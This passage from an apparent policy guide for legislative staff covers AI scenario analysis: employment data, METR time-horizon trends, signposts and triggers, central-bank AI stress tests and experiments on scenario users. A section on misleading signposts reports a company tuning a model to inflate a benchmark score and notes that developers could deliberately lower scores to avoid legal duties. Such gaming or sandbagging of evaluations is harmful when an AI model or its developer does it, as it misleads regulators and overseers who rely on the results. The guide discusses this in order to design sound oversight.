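- Known: From late 2022 to September 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations exposed to AI fell relative to other occupations. One large study of payroll records puts the fall at 16%.
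- Known: A national survey found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with older graduates. It counts a graduate who takes a job in a shop as employed.

**Uncertain**

- Uncertain: AI probably (55–75%) caused most of the fall in young people's employment in exposed occupations.
- Confidence in that estimate is low. Some of the slowdown may have begun before the main AI models came out, and few data show who uses AI at work.
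- Adding occupations to the wage records that employers already file would help to settle the question.

**Contested**

- Contested, over models: Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy gradually, as electricity did.
- Contested, over values: People disagree about what the country owes a graduate who never finds a first job. More data will not settle this.

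**Choices for the senator**

1. Support the bill as it stands. Benefits would last up to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps, but people who have never had a job would generally get nothing.
2. Add help for first-time jobseekers. Congress would have to decide how much to spend on them, and whether to help those whose difficulties have nothing to do with AI.
3. Pay for better data and decide later. This costs little, but young people who need help now would have to wait.

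## Keeping the analysis current

The model briefing page is dated December 2026, and parts of it could be out of date by spring. Staff can't repeat the whole analysis every few months, so they need a quick way to find out which conclusions still hold.

### How two sets of scenarios aged

Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025 for the OECD's four scenarios. In the scenario where progress stalls, AI in mid-2030 completes software tasks about four hours long with a 50% success rate. The paper came out in February 2026, and the Government Office for Science later put the figure for that month at 12 hours. AI had therefore already passed the stall scenario's 2030 level when the paper was published.

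METR's November figures come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports up to 27 hours on new tasks and a doubling about every 3.6 months.

| OECD scenario | Software time horizon in mid-2030 | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | 4 hours | Overtaken |
| Progress slows | 2 days | METR's figure is more than half of this |
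| Progress continues | 24 days | Open |
| Progress accelerates | Over a month | Open |

These appear to be 24-hour days, since Hobbs and colleagues count a month as 43,830 minutes. Two days would then be 48 hours of work, which AI would reach in about three months at METR's latest pace.

On this measure, even the fastest scenario was too slow. Hobbs and colleagues started from 137 minutes. If their accelerating path began in October 2025, it would reach about nine hours by November 2026. It would reach 14 hours if it started from the 217 minutes they report for GPT-5. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks, but 27 hours is well above both figures.

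The accelerating scenario requires AI to match people at most mental abilities, so faster progress in a few areas doesn't mean it has come true. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. METR also tested models on tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

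Time horizons are even weaker evidence about adoption and employment. By October 2026 there was still no clear effect on total US employment, although the horizon had grown many times over. The UK office's scenarios of a boom (Augmented Growth) and a wave of layoffs (Transformation Economy) both remain possible. The new figures count somewhat against Slow Burn and Open Frontier, in which progress slows, but a slowdown could still come before 2030.

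The UK Government Office for Science built its first AI scenarios quickly for a summit in November 2023 and warned that parts might soon be dated. It published them in April 2025 and had to replace them in June 2026. Between March 2024 and February 2026, the software time horizon had risen from about 4 minutes to 12 hours. The Chinese company DeepSeek had also ended America's uncontested lead in AI, and US policy had shifted from safety towards growth.

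The office added Augmented Growth and a separate axis for labour displacement, and rewrote all the evidence behind its critical uncertainties. It largely kept the uncertainties, but moved constraints such as computing power from the access axis to the capability axis. It also focused on outcomes in 2030, such as which mental tasks people will still do better than AI, because details about particular models date quickly.

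The axes lasted much better than the evidence, so staff can update the evidence every few months and rebuild the scenarios only when an important assumption fails. They should also list the claims that have changed, because a department that tested a policy against the 2023 scenarios would have trouble finding the changes in a complete rewrite.

### Finding the assumptions that matter

Around the end of the Cold War, James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed *assumption-based planning* for the US Army. The planner looks for assumptions that are both load-bearing (the plan must change if they fail) and vulnerable (they could plausibly fail during the plan's lifetime). The planner gives each one a signpost, an observable sign of whether it still holds, and then considers shaping actions, which help the assumption hold, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

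Wyden's bill rests on the assumption that serious job losses from AI would raise the jobless rate. That assumption could fail because firms might simply stop hiring beginners. Hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI would be a good signpost. Congress could shape events by subsidising firms that train beginners, or hedge by giving the Department of Labor a dormant power to support first-time jobseekers.

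*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, a method that Marjolijn Haasnoot, Jan Kwakkel and colleagues published in 2013, adds a plan for what to do next. The planner works out when each measure would stop meeting its goal and which measures could then replace it. The results are drawn as a diagram like a metro map, where stations mark the points at which the government can switch from one measure to another.

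The best-known plan of this kind is Thames Estuary 2100, which England's Environment Agency published in 2012 to protect London from flooding. The agency planned for a sea-level rise of about 90 centimetres by 2100 but considered a worst case of 2.7 metres. It therefore began by maintaining and improving the existing defences, and kept larger options open, including a new barrier across the river. It tracks ten indicators, such as sea level and the condition of the defences, and reviews the plan every five years, more thoroughly every ten. After the first ten-year review, the agency moved the deadline for raising the walls upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050.

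Even flood indicators need interpretation. The agency closed the Barrier 50 times in the winter of 2013–14, far more than usual. Of those closures, 41 were to deal with high flows in the river, so the total alone could have misled someone looking for the effects of a rising sea.

The agency also allows for construction time. It expects to need a decision on the Barrier's future by 2040 so that any replacement can be ready by about 2070. A legislature needs lead time too. If a signpost doubles every *D* months and a new rule takes *L* months to prepare, the trigger should be the level at which the old rule fails, divided by 2^(*L*/*D*).

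Suppose a rule stops working once AI can do a month's work, or 160 hours, and replacing it takes a year. If the length of work AI can do doubles every seven months, work on the replacement should start when that length reaches about 49 hours. If it doubles every 3.6 months, work should start at about 16 hours, which is already below METR's latest figure. A committee in that position should start now.

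### The maintenance procedure

1. List the assumptions behind each conclusion, and mark those that are load-bearing and vulnerable.
2. Attach a signpost to each, preferably one that somebody outside the AI industry measures.
3. Set a trigger early enough to leave time for a response.
4. Name who checks the signpost, how often, and whom they must tell.
5. Record every claim that changes category, the reason, and the conclusions that relied on it.

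For Wyden's bill, the result might look like this. The trigger levels are invented.

| Assumption | Signpost | Trigger for a review | Who checks, and how often |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI job losses would raise the jobless rate | Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations, relative to others | A further fall of 5% within a year | Bureau of Labor Statistics, quarterly |
| Most people who lose a job to AI find another within 52 weeks | Share of workers laid off from exposed occupations who are still jobless after a year | 25% | Department of Labor, quarterly |
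| AI cannot do a week's office work unaided | Time horizon at an 80% success rate, plus trials in real offices | 40 hours, or success in most trials | Two independent evaluators, quarterly |
| Firms adopt AI gradually | Share of firms that use AI for most office tasks | 20% | Census Bureau, twice a year |

### RAND's triggers

Sarma and colleagues propose two triggers for revisiting plans that assume AGI is far away: AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI systems substantially automating more than 50% of AI research.

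They argue that yearly assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. They want monitoring that works more like quantitative finance, where analysts follow many imperfect signals in real time and look for sudden breaks as well as trends.

METR's figures support them. If two working weeks are 80 hours, the time horizon would reach that length in about six months at the current pace. It would grow tenfold between yearly checks and by about 80% between quarterly ones. Even RAND's own report is not consistently up to date. In one chapter, Sarma and colleagues give scores of roughly 85% and 70% for two models on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar reasoning puzzles, but a table in the next chapter lists frontier models as "well below expert level" on such tasks.

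Staff can update the signposts every quarter and leave the rule alone until a trigger is met or a statutory review date arrives. Frequent changes to the law would make it hard for companies to plan.

Sarma and colleagues also warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has passed professional examinations and mastered tests meant to last for years, but policy did not change dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and the right response depends on the circumstances. This warning is hard to reconcile with their call for explicit triggers. A sensible compromise is for a trigger to require a named body to hold a review by a fixed date and publish its decision. Automatic responses suit cases like Wyden's bill, where an official statistic measures the problem and Congress has already agreed on the remedy.

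### When signposts mislead

A test stops being a useful signpost once all the leading models do well on it. On MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, close to human experts. Many later models scored in the high 80s, so it was hard to tell them apart by their results. Lee (2026) warned in April, in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, that METR's chart might soon be obsolete too.

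METR responded by adding longer tasks, but replacing a test makes it harder to follow a trend. Someone who compared February's 12 hours with November's 27 would calculate a doubling time of nearly eight months, more than twice METR's estimate, probably because the two figures come from different sets of tasks. A trigger should therefore name the version of the test, and evaluators should run older models on each new version.

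Companies can also game a test. Sarma and colleagues report that the model Meta entered in a public ranking was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released. Meta wanted a high score, but a developer may prefer a low one if a high score brings legal duties. Keeping the questions secret makes scores harder to inflate but does little to stop a developer from deliberately lowering them. Evaluators also need access to the model and to records of how the company uses it.

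Some signposts measure the wrong thing. METR (2026) pointed out in January that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most human tasks that last months require collaboration. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that AI does substantially worse when evaluators judge its work as a whole instead of scoring it by algorithm. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that estimates derived from METR's measure, at an 80% success rate, were 33 times the time horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times that in Google's. Naam was testing extrapolations rather than METR's direct measurements, but gaps that large are a good reason to check benchmarks against real work.

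### Disputes over whether AI has crossed a line

Whether a model has crossed a task-length threshold can depend entirely on the success rate required. GPT-5 could complete 217-minute software tasks half the time, but it reached an 80% success rate only on 26-minute tasks. A legal trigger set at "four hours" without a success rate is therefore open to legal challenge.

Human completion times are also uncertain. As of January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would multiply or divide time horizons by 2.3. Applying this factor to METR's latest figure gives a range of 12 to 62 hours, so people could dispute whether a 40-hour trigger had been met.

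But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. At METR's current pace, a factor of 2.3 is about four months of progress, and the parties could easily spend longer in court. If crossing the threshold only triggers a review, it is better to set it low and accept some false alarms.

Legislators should also avoid triggers such as "when the time horizon has grown tenfold", because one tenfold increase can be much harder to achieve than another. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

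RAND's 50% line for AI research would be even harder to check, because most of the evidence belongs to the companies. Anthropic gave METR access to confidential information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. According to Newsroom America, one finding was that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

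A company could therefore sincerely deny that it had reached 50%. A law using this trigger would have to define what counts as automated research, give a named evaluator access to the records, and let that evaluator's finding start the review even if the company objects.

### Recording what changed

A short log lets readers see which claims have moved and why.

| Claim | Earlier label | Label in December 2026 | Reason |
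|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress will stall at about the level of late 2025 | Uncertain (October 2025) | Known to be false | Time horizons of 12 hours in February and up to 27 in November |
| The software time horizon doubles about every seven months | Known, for 2019 to 2025 | Still known for those years, but no longer current | METR's estimate of 3.6 months |
| AI has had no clear effect on total US employment | Known (October 2026) | Known | No change; check again next quarter |

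Analysts can also use a log to check whether they keep making the same mistake. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, which consists of mathematics problems. If most corrections go in one direction, the remaining estimates probably need to move the same way. Forecasters can also predict progress too early. In late 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, moved a forecast of AGI from about 2027 to about 2030.

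When an entry changes, staff should send the correction to everyone who received the original briefing, because a senator may still be quoting the old version.

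## What governments have done with such analyses, and whether they help

When officials say they have used a scenario analysis, they may mean that somebody read it, that a team spent a day discussing it, or that it changed a policy. Governments have published some evidence that officials read and discuss AI scenarios, but very little that a scenario changed a decision.

### Britain's claim of wide use

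In June 2026 the Government Office for Science wrote that departments across government had used its first AI scenarios to stress-test policies, and that the scenarios were "in regular demand". There is no example in the document's foreword or introduction of a department that did so or a policy that changed. The claim may well be true even so, because officials rarely publish their working papers and a department has little reason to publicise flaws in its own policy. But Parliament can't tell from the claim whether the scenarios changed any policy. A department could show this in two sentences, saying what it changed and which scenario revealed the problem.

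The office has said more about how departments should use the new set, and Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) lists its suggestions. The office suggests that teams ask how they would meet their objectives in each scenario, what they would have to monitor to know which scenario was developing, and whether their own proposal makes some scenarios more likely. The last question is easy to forget because the scenarios leave out UK policy.

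The office also recommends "backcasting", in which a team picks a desirable future and works backwards to the steps that would lead there. Unlike a stress test, this requires somebody to decide which future is desirable, which is a value judgement for ministers and Parliament rather than for the team.

### A workshop in Ottawa

On March 26, 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop on AI and national security with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. About 30 people came, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the five scenarios participants discussed and the policies some of them suggested.

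There is good evidence that Canadian officials spent a day on these futures, but the summary contains no evidence that the government adopted any of the recommendations. The summary also states that it does not necessarily reflect the views of everyone who attended. Participants had agreed not to reveal who said what, which helps officials speak freely but prevents outsiders from finding out whether the intelligence officials agreed with the AI researchers.

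### Stress tests for banks

Financial regulators have a more formal tool, the stress test, in which a supervisor describes a severe but plausible shock and firms work out how they would cope. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee found that neither the Bank of England nor the Financial Conduct Authority ran AI-specific stress tests, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). The committee wanted tests that would prepare firms for market shocks triggered by automated systems, according to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026).

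The Bank denied that it was taking a "wait and see" approach. Deputy governor Breeden (2026) wrote in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that the Bank was already analysing scenarios for AI investment and adoption, and was working to include AI in its cyber and operational tests. It was also developing simulations with foreign counterparts to find out when AI trading agents would all react the same way and worsen a crisis. Simulation is a sensible way to study a danger with few past cases.

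The Bank has now announced that its 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test will include a scenario involving the most capable AI models, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). In December 2026 the authorities also planned to rehearse how they would coordinate during several AI-related incidents at once.

The 2027 test does not quite meet the committee's request, because it is about disrupted services and the committee was worried about markets. A system-wide exercise could cover markets, but Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported in October that AI was only one option for the next such exercise. The current one does include a fall in AI valuations, as part of a wider recession. In March, Bloomberg's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (2026) described another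 possibility, in which AI destroys jobs and people default on their loans. A legislator who hears that a regulator is running an "AI stress test" should ask which of these shocks it covers.

The committee may have prompted the 2027 test, but there are two other possible explanations. The Bank had already called stress tests valuable for understanding AI in April 2025, and its governor said that AI had become "a very big issue" for cyber security since the spring of 2026. MPA's *Bank of England to stress test AI risk to UK's financial system* reports that the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, was pleased that the Bank was acting "to some extent".

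### Three scenarios for cyberattacks

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, has already used AI scenarios. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report July 2026* (2026) describes three futures that depend on how much better AI becomes at hacking, how quickly criminals get access to it, and how quickly firms fix their weaknesses. In the best case, all three go well and the backlog of unfixed flaws stays roughly stable. In the worst, all three go badly and criminals may be able to exploit the same flaw at many firms at once. In the third, large firms strengthen their defences, but trouble at a shared supplier spreads to several of them.

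Firms have to patch their software much more often and much faster in every scenario, so preparing for that is a robust option. But the committee points out that hurried patches cause errors and outages.

The scenarios would be more useful to regulators if they varied the three factors separately. In the best and worst cases all three change together, so regulators cannot tell which one matters most. A scenario in which AI's hacking ability improves rapidly but firms adapt just as fast would show how much protection faster patching can give.

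Here too it is hard to prove that the scenarios influenced anything. The practical steps the committee urges on firms come from a joint statement that the Bank and other authorities issued in May, two months before the scenarios were published. Officials may have had the scenarios in mind by then, but the published record doesn't show it.

These exercises are also slow. According to the Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*, the 2026 round began in April and covers a failure at a cloud computing provider, with findings due to be published in summer 2027. If the 2027 round also takes about 15 months, its findings will come out in 2028. At the pace METR measured in November, AI's software time horizon would grow about 18-fold in 15 months. The Bank could give firms interim findings or update the attacker's abilities partway through.

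### What Congress has ordered

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act, requires the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI by April 1, 2026. The committee must analyse the "forecasted trajectory" of technologies that could lead to AGI, assess what adversaries might do with AI, and propose a policy for the Pentagon's use of it. The section does not use the word "scenario", so the committee could meet these requirements using a single forecast of the technology, without testing its policy against a different future.

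In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out that Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own, and that it might meet only three or four times before its report is due on January 31, 2027. As of June 30, 2026, they had found no public sign that the committee existed, though it may exist anyway, since the law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce it. Lawmakers will be able to judge its work by the report, which must be unclassified and available to the public.

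A Republican congressman from North Carolina has proposed something much closer to scenario analysis. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) would change the 2027 defence bill to have the Pentagon run scenario exercises and wargames on AGI and write a response plan for the crises they reveal. Officials would then look for gaps in their legal powers, staff and relationships that would stop them from carrying out the plan. This last duty is the most valuable because it would identify things Congress can change.

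### What climate stress tests changed

Central banks have more experience with climate scenarios. In 2021 and 2022, the Bank of England had large British banks and insurers estimate their losses over 30 years if governments acted early on climate change, acted late, or did nothing more. The Bank concluded that firms which failed to respond could lose around 10–15% of their annual profits on average. It had said in advance that it would not use the results to set how much capital each firm must hold against losses.

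The European Central Bank ran a climate stress test of 104 banks in 2022 and found that about 60% had no system for such tests. It used the results in its supervisory reviews, but they had no direct effect on capital requirements. The Federal Reserve's 2023 pilot with six large American banks had no consequences for capital either.

The tests did change what banks and supervisors knew. Banks had to collect data on their borrowers' exposure to floods and carbon prices, and supervisors learned which firms couldn't do it. In December 2025 the Bank of England's supervisory arm issued more detailed expectations on climate risk, including how firms should use scenarios. This was arguably a result of several years of exercises, though other research and international standards also contributed. Such gains can be reversed, as when American banking regulators withdrew their principles on climate risk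 for large banks in October 2025.

Climate scenarios also show what can happen when a contested estimate becomes a background assumption. Many supervisors rely on scenarios from the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and regulators. In 2024 the network based its estimates of economic damage on a new paper in *Nature*, and projected losses rose sharply. Critics then found that faulty data for Uzbekistan had a large effect on the results, and the journal retracted the paper in December 2025. A bank that had used the new estimate would have had to repeat its analysis to get a usable figure, unless it had also reported its losses under an older estimate.

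AI tests will probably be harder to do well than climate tests, because climate modellers can start from well-established physics, while an AI scenario has fewer known elements and goes out of date much sooner. But regulators can copy what worked in the climate tests by asking each firm for evidence that it could carry out its response, and following up with firms that can't provide it.

### Experiments on people who use scenarios

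*Multiple Scenario Development* (Schoemaker, 1993) tested whether scenarios improve judgement by measuring their effect on confidence ranges. When people give 90% ranges for quantities such as next year's oil price, nine in ten of those ranges should contain the true value, but most people make their ranges much too narrow. In the study, business students gave ranges before and after working with scenarios, and the ranges tended to widen.

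That is encouraging, since overconfidence is the usual problem, but a wider range is not necessarily better. A student who said that oil would cost between $1 and $1,000 would almost always be right but help no one. To show an improvement, an experimenter also has to check how often the ranges contain the true value.

In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2015) had practitioners, instead of students, judge investments before and after using scenarios. The scenarios did not consistently raise or lower their confidence. Their opinion of an investment rose or fell with how well it did in the scenario they had just used, and they tended to favour more flexible options afterwards.

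Advocates of the method would welcome the shift towards flexibility, which fits the case for adjustable rules. The other result is more worrying, because if experts think better of an investment after seeing a future that suits it, whoever picks the scenarios can influence their judgement. A committee should therefore make sure each member sees at least one future in which the bill works and one in which it does harm before anyone says how they will vote.

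Adding detail can also make a scenario seem more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 professional forecasters, and they published the results in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). Some forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The second can't be more likely than the first, because it only adds a condition. Yet the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, and 0.14% for the suspension alone. The invasion gave forecasters a reason for the suspension, which made it more believable.

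Schoemaker thought scenarios make good use of this weakness, since a convincing story makes people take seriously a future they would otherwise ignore. This works only if the set contains several equally convincing stories. Readers given one vivid account of an AI takeover and three dull paragraphs about slow progress will be worse informed than if they had read no scenarios.

*Simulating Policy Impacts* (Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2024) is the experiment closest to lawmaking. It used GPT-4 to write pairs of short stories about harm from generative AI in the media. One story in each pair was set in a world with the EU AI Act's transparency rules, which require labels on some AI-made content, and the other in a world without them. 234 people rated the stories on severity, plausibility, the scale of the harm and its effect on vulnerable groups. They thought the rules reduced harm to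 jobs and well-being but did little for social cohesion or security.

A committee could use this method on a draft clause within days, and at little expense, to find out where the public expects the rule to fail. It doesn't measure what the rule would do. GPT-4 determined how each story changed once the law was in place, so a rating may reflect the model's assumptions about labels as much as the reader's judgement. The method would be more informative if a supporter and an opponent of the rule each wrote a version too.

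A forecasting tournament run for American intelligence agencies provides a rare test of scenario thinking against real events. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to training in probability, training in scenario thinking, or no training. Probability training improved the accuracy of forecasts more than scenario training did. This is only weak evidence against scenarios, which are not meant as predictions, but it is another reason to print forecasts beside them.

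### Hidden advocacy and missing proof

The choice of scenarios can favour a policy even when the scenarios appear only to describe the future. Cass-Beggs and da Mota say they selected the Ottawa scenarios to illuminate "largely neglected risks". Three of the five involve superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human abilities), and the suggested response to all three is international cooperation. CIGI's Global AI Risks Initiative, which co-hosted the workshop, exists to promote international governance of AI.

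None of this makes the recommendations wrong, and national security planners have good reason to study neglected dangers. But a reader who counted the scenarios might think superintelligence by 2030 was more likely than not. Cass-Beggs and da Mota don't claim that, and they accept that it is reasonable to question whether such systems are possible so soon. They add, in a footnote that should be in the main text, that how much risk society accepts is a political decision.

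Sponsors can also shape an analysis by deciding who does it and which options it covers. The Pentagon committee consists largely of senior defence officials and officers, who will assess the risks of technology their own organisations want to buy. Alongside the scenario exercises, Harrigan's amendment would have the Pentagon assess the value of running its own secure project to build AGI. An official who favoured that project could easily write scenarios in which the country needed it.

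Defenders of scenarios usually point out that every kind of policy advice involves such choices. A cost estimate also depends on what the analyst decides to count, and readers are less likely to notice that decision because a number looks more objective than a story. This shows only that scenarios are no worse than the alternatives. A stronger defence is that the bias in a scenario set is fairly easy to correct. The sponsor can publish the futures it rejected, as CFG did, let opponents add one of their own, and keep policy recommendations in a separate document. These steps take little effort, so readers have reason to distrust a sponsor who refuses all of them.

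No study seems to have shown that scenario analysis leads to better laws, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Such a study would be difficult because legislatures pass few comparable bills, the results take years to appear, and people disagree about what a good law is. A committee that spends two months on scenarios also has that much less time for hearings and drafting.

Supporters can still make a smaller claim that is easier to check. A scenario that exposes a gap in a bill, such as the gap for first-time jobseekers in Wyden's bill, is useful even if the future it describes never happens. But staff might have noticed that gap without a scenario, so it is still worth measuring how much the method adds.

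A legislature could run a modest trial to test whether scenario analysis helps drafters find mistakes. It could give the same policy brief to 20 drafting teams and have ten of them, chosen at random, test their drafts against scenarios. The others would spend the same time on ordinary consultation. Reviewers who didn't know which team had written which draft would then check every draft for failures, using scenarios that no team had seen. The trial would take months rather than decades, though it would not show which law worked better in practice.

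### A checklist for committee staff

Staff can use these questions to judge a finished analysis. They should send it back if it fails either of the first two, even if the rest is well written.

1. **Are the labels right?** Pick three claims marked as known and check the date, scope and source of each.
2. **Could the bill lose?** At least one scenario should make it harmful or unnecessary, and the authors should describe that future as fully as the others.
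3. **Who chose the scenarios?** Look for the sponsor's name, the reasons for the axes, and a list of the futures that the authors dropped.
4. **Would opponents recognise themselves?** Ask one person from each side of the main dispute to read the account of their position.
5. **Do the scenarios come with forecasts?** Each forecast needs a defined event, a date and the name of the forecaster.
6. **Does the conclusion survive other numbers?** Change the most doubtful score or estimate and see whether the preferred option changes.
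7. **Who makes the value choices?** The analysis should set them out and leave them to the members.
8. **When does it expire?** It should name the signposts, the person who checks them and the date of the next update.
9. **What changed because of it?** Record any clause that the committee added, dropped or rewrote, and the scenario that prompted the change.
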